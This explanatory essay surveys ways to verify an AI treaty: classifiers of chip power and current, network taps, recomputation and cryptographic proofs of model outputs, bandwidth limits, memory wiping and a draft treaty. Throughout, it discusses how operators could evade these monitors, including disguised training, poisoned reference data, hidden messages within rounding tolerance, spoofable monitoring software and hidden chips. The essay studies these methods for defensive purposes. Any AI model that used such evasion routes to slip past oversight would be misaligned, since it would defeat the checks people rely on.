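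Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation or video processing. They fitted a random forest, a statistical method that combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, to separate training from everything else. It correctly classified 98.2% of runs that were not used to fit it. It identified 98.9% of training and mislabeled 3.06% of the other work as training. When they left one chip model out of the fitting data and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%, so a verifier might not need to refit the classifier for every new chip.

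They also ran five rounds in which they disguised training runs and then improved the classifier in response. On kinds of disguise it had not seen before, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average, excluding disguises that exploited knowledge of how it worked. It did worst, at 43 to 87%, against disguises that drew on knowledge of how an earlier version worked. It caught at least 99.6% of attempts to hide training across several connected chips, which is encouraging for a treaty because large-scale training needs many chips.

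All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. A state that controls its own data center could replace them with false ones unless the hardware prevented it. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a tamper-resistant way of reading the sensors, a cryptographic signature on every reading, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring software. A treaty could not rely on the classifier until these protections were in place. David (in Somerville), a forum writer who disclaims expertise, surveyed the field in December 2026 in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. If so, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down until better tools allowed them to reopen.

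### Detecting training from the supply current

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing to one Nvidia H200 about 200,000 times a second, using a probe clamped around a power cable instead of the chip's own sensors. The verifier would own the probe, so the operator could not falsify its readings through software. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All of the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights, whereas Kimi K2.6 has a trillion.

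Unlike Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which learned what training looks like, Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. It flagged any five-second stretch that looked different, but raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five successive stretches, so that it would not react to every odd moment. On the test day, Kimpson inserted episodes of training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes into ordinary inference. The detector caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

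The results depended heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would at least notice such a failure. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous. If training takes place while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any unusual alarms. Giving the monitor known examples of training will expose some of these failures, but not all, so the verifier would have to control the recording session closely. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts to the detector, the condition in which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst.

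### 270,000 alarms a day

One false alarm in 8.8 hours, or about 2.7 a day, is a good result for one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce roughly 270,000 false alarms a day. No inspectorate could follow up that many, even with the mildest response.

However, a single alarm is weak evidence for any particular rate. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours is statistically compatible with anything from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day across 100,000 chips. The alarm occurred while the chip was idle rather than generating tokens, so a busy cluster might do better. It might also do much worse, because customers in a real data center run many different models and programs, while Kimpson's monitor had to recognize only three activities of one small model on one chip. The calculation shows that a rate that seems low in a laboratory can be far too high for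 a data center, but it doesn't predict what a mature system would achieve.

A verifier could remove many false alarms by looking at several chips together. At Kimpson's rate, each chip would raise a false alarm in about one minute out of 530. If these false alarms were independent, all eight chips in a server would almost never raise one in the same minute, while a large model running across them should affect all eight. But chips in one server usually run the same software and share the same power and cooling. A legitimate software update could set off every alarm at once, and if this happened across a whole cluster, it would look much like a large violation.

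### Training, inference and the covert model

Both studies tested whether a detector could separate training from inference, but not whether it could separate one model's inference from another's. A verifier would need the second ability to find a covert model trained before the treaty began. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly label such a model's work "not training". Their language-model runs ranged from TinyLlama, a very small model, to the far larger DeepSeek-V3, and the classifier was meant to put them all in the same category.

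The amount of computation training requires helps to reveal it. After a model processes a piece of text, training requires a backward pass through the model to work out how to change the weights. This takes about twice as much computation as the first pass, so training needs about three times as much as inference for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can move the resulting energy use around but cannot eliminate it without ceasing to train. No comparable rule separates a permitted model from a forbidden one, because a covert model may be larger than a listed model or the same size but better trained.

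Kimpson's approach is more promising here because it flags anything unlike the declared work, whether or not it is training. It can also detect differences within inference. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the reference, the detector flagged all of it, although the model was the same. A covert model with a different architecture might be flagged too. But so might a newly approved model, a software update or a change in the length of customers' questions, and the verifier would have to add each of these to the reference. As the range of permitted work grows, the detector has to accept a wider range of signals, and a covert model's signal is more likely to fall within it.

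Accounting by signature therefore has the same difficulty as other attempts to recognize a model from outside. The utilization and power methods avoid this difficulty because they compare amounts of work, regardless of what the work looked like. They can expose a covert model that runs in undeclared time, if it uses more time than the margin of error. If a false declaration covers that time, the hours will balance, and only a check on what the chips computed can show that the declaration is false.

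## The case for checking the inference itself

A verifier can check the inference itself by testing whether a listed model, given the recorded input, produces the recorded output. The verifier then does not have to rely on the operator's word for which model ran. The verifier also does not need to know anything about the covert model, or even that one exists, because any output that no listed model can reproduce needs an explanation.

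Checking the inference itself answers the similarity argument, because two different models given the same question and random numbers will almost never write the same thousand words.

### Registering the models

The procedure starts before deployment. Cankaya sketches treaty rules under which every AI system needs approval before use, even if only its developer will use it. Developers would also give at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment to each model version they save during training. The commitment is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The independent body can therefore confirm later that a file is the registered model without ever having held the weights.

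The register has to cover more than weights, because the same weights can give different outputs under different inference code, number formats or sampling settings. Cankaya also wants developers to register the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Every customized version of a model would need its own entry, so a register for today's market would be long.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and is commercially useful. An auditor could confirm that the model in service is the one outsiders evaluated, and a developer could find out whether an insider had tampered with it, so companies may build part of the system for their own reasons. *AI Verification is needed*, from Amodo, a company that makes verification tools, says a treaty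 might similarly need to verify, among other things, that a data center is serving one specific model that has passed certain tests. However, confirming which model is running does not establish everything it can do.

### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's principle is to record everything and examine a random sample afterward. The full records contain customers' questions and trade secrets, so the data center's owner keeps them and the verifier receives only their hashes. If the owner later alters a record, the verifier will notice when it asks to see that record.

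*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a network tap that would produce these hashes. The taps would cover every link between the data center's computers and the outside world, behind the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic. Each tap would hash the contents of every packet and send the hash to the verifier. To block hidden messages, it would also overwrite the parts of each packet's header that could carry them and even out the timing of the packets.

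The overwriting requires random numbers that neither side can choose. The owner's and verifier's equipment each commit to a number before either reveals it, and the tap uses the combination. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. Neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other. This matters because no single inspection technique gives enough assurance that an advanced chip has no hidden functions.

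So far the tap exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. Storage may cost more. Services that display an answer as the model writes it can wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second would generate 80 megabytes of records a second, or about 7 terabytes a day before compression.

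### Recomputing a sample

The verifier chooses which records to examine only after it has the hashes. If the operator knew the choice in advance, it could use the listed model for those requests and the covert model for the rest.

The owner takes the chosen records into an isolated facility, where computers check them against their hashes. Chips that the verifier trusts then run the listed model on the recorded input, and the facility compares the new output with the recorded one. It releases only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the outputs match. Cankaya proposes that several machines of different origin repeat the work, so that the result does not depend on any one of them.

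Recomputation can be faster than the original inference, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process it in parallel, as a model does with its input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that this parallel processing is often three to five times as fast as generation.

If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

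If a fraction f of the records is false, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the state escapes detection only if all n checks miss. When 0.1% of records are false, 5,000 checks have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one, and 1,000 checks have a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ f checks.

The formula gives an encouraging result for a whole country. Suppose a covert model used 5,000 of the 29 million H100-equivalents estimated earlier for the United States, all in declared data centers. If records were spread evenly over the computing, about 0.017% would be false, and about 17,400 checks would give a 95% chance of finding one. An account of total computing with a 1% error could miss a violation more than fifty times as large.

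In practice, the records would not be spread evenly. One long agentic task can use thousands of times as much computing as a short question, so the verifier should sample by tokens or computing time instead of by request.

A verifier can deter a violation without being nearly certain to detect it. Cankaya adopts a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 50% chance of detection, the loss only has to be more than twice the state's expected gain.

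The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it detects only half of them, the 99.3% in the example falls to about 92%. False alarms do more damage. The 5,000 checks would include about five false records, but if accurate records failed the comparison 1% of the time, the verifier would also have about 50 false alarms to investigate.

### Work that leaves no record

Sampling can expose a false record but not a missing one. Taps at the boundary of a data center prevent the results of covert workloads from leaving through the tapped cables, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps do not directly prevent the workloads themselves. If a covert model's output stayed in the building, for example because other computers there used it, only taps on the internal network could record it.

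A verifier therefore still needs other controls, including the chip-hour balance, with its own meters for idle time. Computer memory could hold hidden weights or store results until someone could remove them, so some proposals add bandwidth limits and regular memory wipes. Results could also leave by radio or sound, or someone could carry them out. Cankaya would have the verifier install radio and acoustic sensors that transmit only an alarm. Inspectors would also monitor the perimeter, who goes in and out, and which devices they handle.

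To cheat, a state would have to make a tap produce plausible hashes that would also pass a later check, because the verifier would notice if the tap were disabled and the hashes stopped. Cankaya concedes that the state could practice on its own copy of the equipment until an attack worked reliably. Even then, the state would have to defeat all the layers at once, every time.

These measures apply only where the verifier has access. They are most useful against a covert model running under a false declaration in a declared data center. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared chips from their design, and exempt government computing would have no taps either.

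### Why honest runs differ

Comparing outputs is difficult because a model often gives different answers to the same input. Chips round their results, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again leave 1,000. If it added the two fours first and then added 8 to 1,000, it would round 1,008 to 1,010.

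On a real server, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and another customer's request can affect which ones a token uses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. One changed token can change the rest of an answer.

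Their method, Token-DiFR, prevents a small difference from spreading. The verifier feeds in the recorded answer and works out, at each position, which token the listed model would have chosen after the recorded tokens before it. Models normally choose partly at random, so the operator and the verifier also share a seed, a number from which both generate the same random noise. Each possible next token gets a score:

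score = the model's rating of the token + temperature × noise

The model picks the token with the highest score. For each position, the verifier recalculates the scores and subtracts the recorded token's score from the highest one. The difference is zero when the recorded token has the highest score, and small when rounding has changed which of two nearly equal scores is higher. It can be large when something other than the listed model chose the token. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

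Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. They then tested the method on altered versions of the same model, including one with its weights stored at only 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behavior. Within 300 tokens, the method could compare an altered output with an honest one and give the altered output the higher score more than 99.9% of the time. These are fairly demanding tests, because a different model would normally depart further from the reference than a compressed copy does.

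Smaller changes can be harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two types of Nvidia chip, the normal variation for one model was wide enough to hide a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The method was also designed for faults that affect all of a provider's outputs, which any sample will reveal. A covert model might account for only one record in a thousand, so the verifier would have to judge each record separately. Judging a single record should work much better for a long report than for a one-line answer.

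A related method, Activation-DiFR, has the operator send a compressed fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs. It detected the 4-bit version from just two tokens. Fingerprints have a serious weakness for a treaty, though, because they show that the listed model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A covert model could have written the answer and the listed model could have read it afterward. Token-DiFR avoids this problem, provided the operator does not choose the seed, because the text has to match the tokens the listed model would choose with the noise from that seed.

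Any tolerance for rounding also leaves some room for hidden messages. If an operator could choose freely between two tokens at 2% of positions, a million tokens could carry about 2.5 kilobytes, or roughly 400 words. That is a tiny fraction of the traffic, but a covert model's most valuable output might be a few hundred words long.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, offers a way to eliminate the tolerance. Its experiments show that two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, give the same result when run under the same circumstances, which include the requests the server processed together. If the operator records those circumstances, the verifier can reproduce the output down to the last bit, without settings that slow the model down. The exception is software that uses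 atomic operations, which can add numbers in whatever order the parts of the chip finish. The verifier does not need chips identical to the operator's, because software can imitate the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips.

With exact recomputation, an honest record fails only if there was a fault or the log is incomplete, so most of the 50 false alarms in the example would disappear. But the method needs constant upkeep, because an update to a math library, a compiler or custom code can change the last bit of a result. Operators would have to register each update, and the verifier would have to test it. A treaty would also have to cover chips from Google and Chinese manufacturers, not only Nvidia's.

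### Proofs in place of recomputation

Recomputation requires running the owner's weights and its customers' words on chips that the verifier trusts. A cryptographic proof would avoid this. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a particular response. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, and anyone with the commitment can check it. Anthropic's suggested uses include consumer products and verifying agreements on the pace of AI development.

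To make a proof, the developer expresses the whole inference as relations between integers. It then encodes the intermediate results so that an error anywhere spreads through much of the encoded data, where a few random checks will almost certainly expose it. Rounded arithmetic doesn't suit this procedure, so FlashProve first converts the model into a version that uses only integers.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. On a single H100, it processed about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 to 21 seconds to check. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covered about 16 million requests.

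FlashProve needed about 72 times as much time per chip as running the same model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites nearly the same range, 71 to 93, from Anthropic's technical report and specifies that the comparison is with the time the model takes to read its input. Because generating text is slower than reading it, proving an answer may take a smaller multiple of the original time than these figures suggest. FlashProve is also a large advance over zkLLM, a 2024 system that, according to Karvonen and colleagues, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

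FlashProve still proves less than a treaty would need. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time. By default, a proof checks only the token the model rated most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but applies a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a proof still passes if an operator cuts the reply short. In tests on two sets of text, the integer version's top-ranked token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Operators would therefore have to serve the integer version to everyone or accept that their real outputs would sometimes fail the check.

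The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the method is sound. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Improvements came within weeks. Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as its serving software, a different baseline from FlashProve's. Its proofs cover the whole reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop, for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents. However, Solberg tested Sable on models of around 30 billion weights, and each proof reveals a little about those weights. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model, so Sable suits open models for now.

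Song instead proves only random samples of the ordinary, rounded computation. The sampling formula also applies here, to blocks of work within one response. At the default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much proof work. The default may satisfy a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model, but it would be far too loose for a treaty. Song has also proved complete replies only on small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, which records each step of a computation and opens randomly chosen parts of the record. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

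A seventyfold overhead would be prohibitive only if the operator had to prove every request. Suppose a data center devotes 0.1% of its computing to verification. If recomputing a request takes as much computing as the original run, the data center can check one request in 1,000, the rate that gave a 95% chance of catching a covert model within 3,000 requests. If a proof takes 72 times as much, the data center can check one in 72,000, and reaching the same 95% chance takes about 216,000 requests. A rack producing 400,000 tokens a second would get through that many 1,000-token requests in about nine minutes, so the overhead is not a good reason to dismiss proofs.

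However, a proof cannot replace the network taps. As Song explains, it shows that the provider holds a valid computation leading to the response, but not which chip ran which computation. An operator could supply a valid proof for every declared answer and still run a covert model on the next rack.

### Plan A's inference-only stage

The most ambitious proposal to use these methods is AI 2040's *Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project (Larsen, Dean, Lifland and three colleagues, July 2026). It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Lui's *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), the plan would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. In the first stage, the verifier would try to establish that monitored chips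 do nothing except run permitted models. Network taps and recomputation would do most of the checking, with bandwidth limits and memory wipes as further safeguards.

One reviewer of the plan asked how a verifier that recomputes a program could tell whether the program was training or inference, especially if someone had disguised the code. A member of the Plan A team replied that the verifier would only have to confirm that the code and the weights were both on the approved lists, without interpreting the code. That is a good answer for a finished model, and it is why the register has to include code.

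The reviewer also worried that the recomputing chips could leak secrets to the verifier who supplied them. If physical isolation limited the leak to one kilobit a second, stealing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years. But a 1,000-character customer request could leak in eight seconds, and a valuable research idea might not take much longer. The team member agreed that this is an open problem. Nobody yet knows how far such leaks can be reduced, or how much exact recomputation would slow down ordinary use.

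Proofs would avoid the leak, and the reviewer argued that sampling could make even a millionfold overhead practical. Specialists had told the team member that long inputs could multiply that overhead by thousands more, because the proof may have to cover every token the model has read. Some past proof systems have also accepted false statements without warning because their equations omitted a necessary condition.

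The biggest problem with covert models may be unmonitored computing. According to the reviewer, the plan's optimistic estimate for this is as little as 0.1% of the world's total. That would slow the training of new models about a thousandfold, which is the purpose of the inference-only stage. But 0.1% of 40 million H100-equivalents is 40,000, more than enough for the 5,000-chip deployment. A state that had finished its model before the agreement could run it there without producing any records for the verifier to sample.

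Lui supports work on inference-only verification, which could help states agree to a coordinated pause in training, but warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on it. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is probably harder but would let some training continue. While training is banned, the register of approved models can stay fixed. Once training resumes, each new model's weights will at first match no entry in the register, and recomputing outputs from listed models cannot show whether the training that produced the new model was allowed.

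## The case for limiting what is permitted

The checks described so far look for a covert model within whatever AI use is permitted. A treaty could instead restrict permitted use enough to make a violation obvious. If the parties had to switch off every large cluster of AI chips, an inspector could recognize a violation with a power meter. Few governments would accept that for long, but milder rules work the same way, by removing innocent explanations for things the verifier might observe.

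### A draft treaty to stop training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the full text of a proposed treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task.

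The draft bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations or giving an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training, such as fine-tuning. Any training run above 10²² operations needs advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴.

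Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose this size based on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

People could keep using existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement began. However, a site would have to switch off its chips if the coalition's technical body could not confirm that the site was obeying the rules. The coalition could also limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, and the draft restricts research into more efficient chips. Together these rules could end the rapid growth in computing, which increases the number of chips covered by a 1% error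 every year.

The draft restricts creating new models much more than using old ones, so a state that secretly ran a model it had finished before the agreement would not, by that alone, exceed a training limit. Scher and colleagues chose this deliberately because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and that it is far easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. They also warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if AI advanced much further before an agreement. A treaty that bans the use of particular models would need further rules, but it could borrow several from this draft.

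### AI data centers in separate buildings

Under the draft, countries would avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except equipment that supports the chips. Scher and colleagues compare this to START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which made monitoring easier by keeping long-range missiles away from space-launch sites.

Power readings are more useful in a building that holds only AI chips, because an unexplained rise in electricity use has to come from the chips or their supporting equipment.

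The location rule is even more useful outside the declared buildings. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents found elsewhere, such as a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, would be a violation, whatever it was running. It is therefore one of the few rules in the draft that apply to covert inference as directly as to covert training.

The inspector still has to find the chips. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The 5,000-chip deployment considered earlier falls between the fairly easy and uncertain sizes. Inside a declared AI data center, separation doesn't help the inspector tell a covert model from a listed one.

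Keeping AI data centers away from military bases would remove another excuse for keeping inspectors out. A government can refuse inspectors entry to a base for reasons unrelated to AI, and outsiders could not tell whether those reasons were genuine. The MIRI draft has no such rule. For sensitive facilities, it allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, which would make the treaty easier to accept but would also make covert AI use easier to hide. A stricter treaty could require any AI data center on a base to move or accept the same checks as other data centers.

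Even separating AI chips from other computers is only an aim in the draft. Many data centers now mix the two, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating them might be more inconvenient than monitoring a mixed building.

### Limits on traffic between chips

A treaty could also limit how fast groups of chips may exchange data. As explained earlier, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference in a project that Scher supervised at MIRI. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and recorded the traffic between them during different kinds of work:

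| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

The proposed limit was 1 megabyte a second, and all the inference traffic stayed below it once the model had loaded. In the low-communication test, two servers each trained separately for 500 steps before combining their results. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still set off the alarm. If the limit were enforced instead of only triggering an alarm, transferring 10 terabytes would take nearly four months rather than little more than an hour.

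The experiment was small, and its limit would not carry over directly to a real data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would exchange about 1.4 megabytes a second with the outside, which is over their limit. A treaty would therefore have to scale the limit to the size of each group of chips. The gap between serving and training would still be very large, since they estimate that training the same model requires roughly 100 gigabytes a second.

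The monitor's security is a more serious problem. It was software running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A treaty would need tamper-resistant hardware on every connection.

Some training may also fit under the limit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores, so much of the computation is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification methods, concludes that bandwidth limits alone might barely slow this kind of training.

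A bandwidth limit alone would not stop a covert model that is already trained. But loading a model did exceed the limit in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, because the weights have to reach the chips before inference can begin. They suggest sending the weights first to a server the verifier trusts. The server would confirm the model is allowed and then pass it on at full speed. A covert model could not use this route, and at 1 megabyte a second, the 500 gigabytes of weights in a model like Kimi K2.6 would take almost six days to arrive.

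### Regular memory wiping

A six-day delay would matter little if the covert model had to load only once, but regularly wiping the memory would force it to start loading again each time.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a verifier could confirm that the chips' memory was wiped. The chips fill their memory with random-looking data that they compute from a number the verifier supplies. The verifier then requests small pieces of this data from random locations. Computing a piece takes longer than reading it from memory, so a fast answer shows that the chip stored it. If the data fills almost all the memory, no room remains for a hidden model. The operator can then reload the approved model through the fast, checked route.

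The essay proposes wiping memory every few minutes as a defense against covert training. Even a small part of a new model, say 3 gigabytes, would take about eight hours to upload at 100 kilobytes a second, so the wipes would erase it before the upload finished. The wipes would also have to be extremely thorough. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, and a 1-gigabyte model could hide in 0.005% of it. The essay suggests that wiping this thorough may be impractical, because chips and servers contain memory that outsiders can't easily inspect.

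The same method could be much less strict against a large finished model. A 500-gigabyte model would fill 2.6% of the rack's memory, so the verifier could tolerate far more uncertainty about what remained after a wipe. It could also wipe less often. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, at most 86 gigabytes could arrive in a day, so a daily wipe would keep out any model larger than that. If each wipe and reload took one minute, wiping every five minutes would take up a fifth of the data center's capacity, while wiping once a day would take up less than 0.1%.

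Wiping is therefore the strongest of these rules against a covert model in a declared data center, but only when combined with the bandwidth limit and the checked route for loading. It would have to cover disks and ordinary memory as well as the AI chips, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying weights in by hand. Small models could still get through. Frequent wiping would also erase the intermediate results that chips store during long tasks, so the chips would have to process the same input again.

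### Plans that would expand permitted use

Several recent proposals would slow AI research by moving computing to customers, which increases the activity that could hide a covert model. The disclosure scheme for AI companies described earlier is one half of Dean and Larsen's plan. The other half is a shift in what the computing does:

| Use of a company's computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
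| Research that advances capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen give an illustrative estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. For a temporary pause, the customers' share would rise to 100%, and any computing customers did not need would sit idle. IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional version. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing to inference and new applications, or to research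 that makes automation safer.

Under Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company with a million H100-equivalents would go from using 190,000 of them to serve customers to using 510,000. A covert model running on 5,000 would then equal 1% of customer inference, down from 2.6%. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing. If all three made this change, another 6 to 10% of the world's AI computing would go to customer inference. The change could therefore slow research while giving a covert model more permitted inference to hide among.

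A company that shifts from research to serving customers does not necessarily become harder to verify overall. It has the same number of chips as before, so a 1% error in counting its computing could hide the same amount. Research code changes constantly and often runs models that nobody has approved yet, while customer inference uses listed models whose outputs a verifier can check by recomputation. A verifier with good records and the ability to recompute outputs might well prefer the company that mostly serves customers. That company would be harder to verify with only power meters, and any check that examines individual requests would raise more false alarms.

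The growth of the industry matters at least as much. Moving from 19% to 51% multiplies customer inference by 2.7, but only once. Epoch AI found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in only a year, without any such policy.

Dean and Larsen do not think a year's delay is enough. They want governments to use the year to prepare a more durable regime, and name MIRI's proposed agreement as one possibility. A country could therefore go from expanding permitted use to restricting it within a few years, and its verifiers would start out looking for covert use among more permitted activity than there is now.

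### The price of strict rules

The MIRI draft would preserve today's AI services if monitoring worked, though people would give up the benefits of better models. If monitoring failed, the rule about switching off chips could end many of those services. The AI Futures Project expects that an international pause without preparation might force each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. This would reduce computing capacity in a market that may already be short of it. Epoch AI thinks a computing shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for long agentic tasks. It thinks the shortage would raise prices and push everyday users toward smaller models.

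Under the draft, large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely. Countries might have to build more data centers to house these chips. The US government would have to compensate owners for any property it seized. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), some agreements could rely on existing hardware, but others would need major investment in equipment for checking compliance.

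The most damaging effect may be the incentive to hide chips. A declared chip would have slow connections to other groups and have its memory erased regularly, and inspectors could order its owner to switch it off. A hidden chip would have none of these restrictions, so each rule that makes declared chips less useful would give states more reason to hide them. States would also know about the treaty before it took effect. Scher and colleagues considered registering the largest data centers first and smaller ones later because inspectors would have limited capacity, but they recognized that the delay would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

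Intelligence agencies could not be sure of finding them all. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that their past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. The paper suggests it would be hard to know whether China had diverted 5% of its computing to secret sites. Based on the earlier estimate, that would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 times the 5,000-chip deployment.

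MIRI has already tightened its draft for a related reason. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original limit left too much room for secret training across many small clusters. The new version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and requires five times as many separate groups of chips, and therefore more technicians who might report it. The limit is still generous for inference, since 1,280 gigabytes could hold two copies of Kimi K2.6's weights.

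The draft treaty gives states a good reason to join, because members could buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision, while sales to other countries would normally be refused. But a state could join, declare most of its chips, hide the rest, and still keep this benefit.

### Relaxing the limits later

Supporters of strict limits can reply that most of these drawbacks would be temporary. A treaty could begin with rules that inspectors can enforce with simple equipment, then relax them as better checks became available. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that verifying the regulation of AI in data centers looks possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

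One such check is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart explain that it could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared workload and control which other chips it connects to. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. If these devices were reliable, a treaty might no longer need to concentrate chips in a few sites. Inspectors could stop wiping memory if they could confirm its contents directly.

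The MIRI draft allows for such changes. Its technical body could propose new thresholds and methods, and could authorize larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The parties would also review the whole agreement every three years. But the United States and China could each veto any change, so strict rules might outlast the need for them if either country benefited from the delay.

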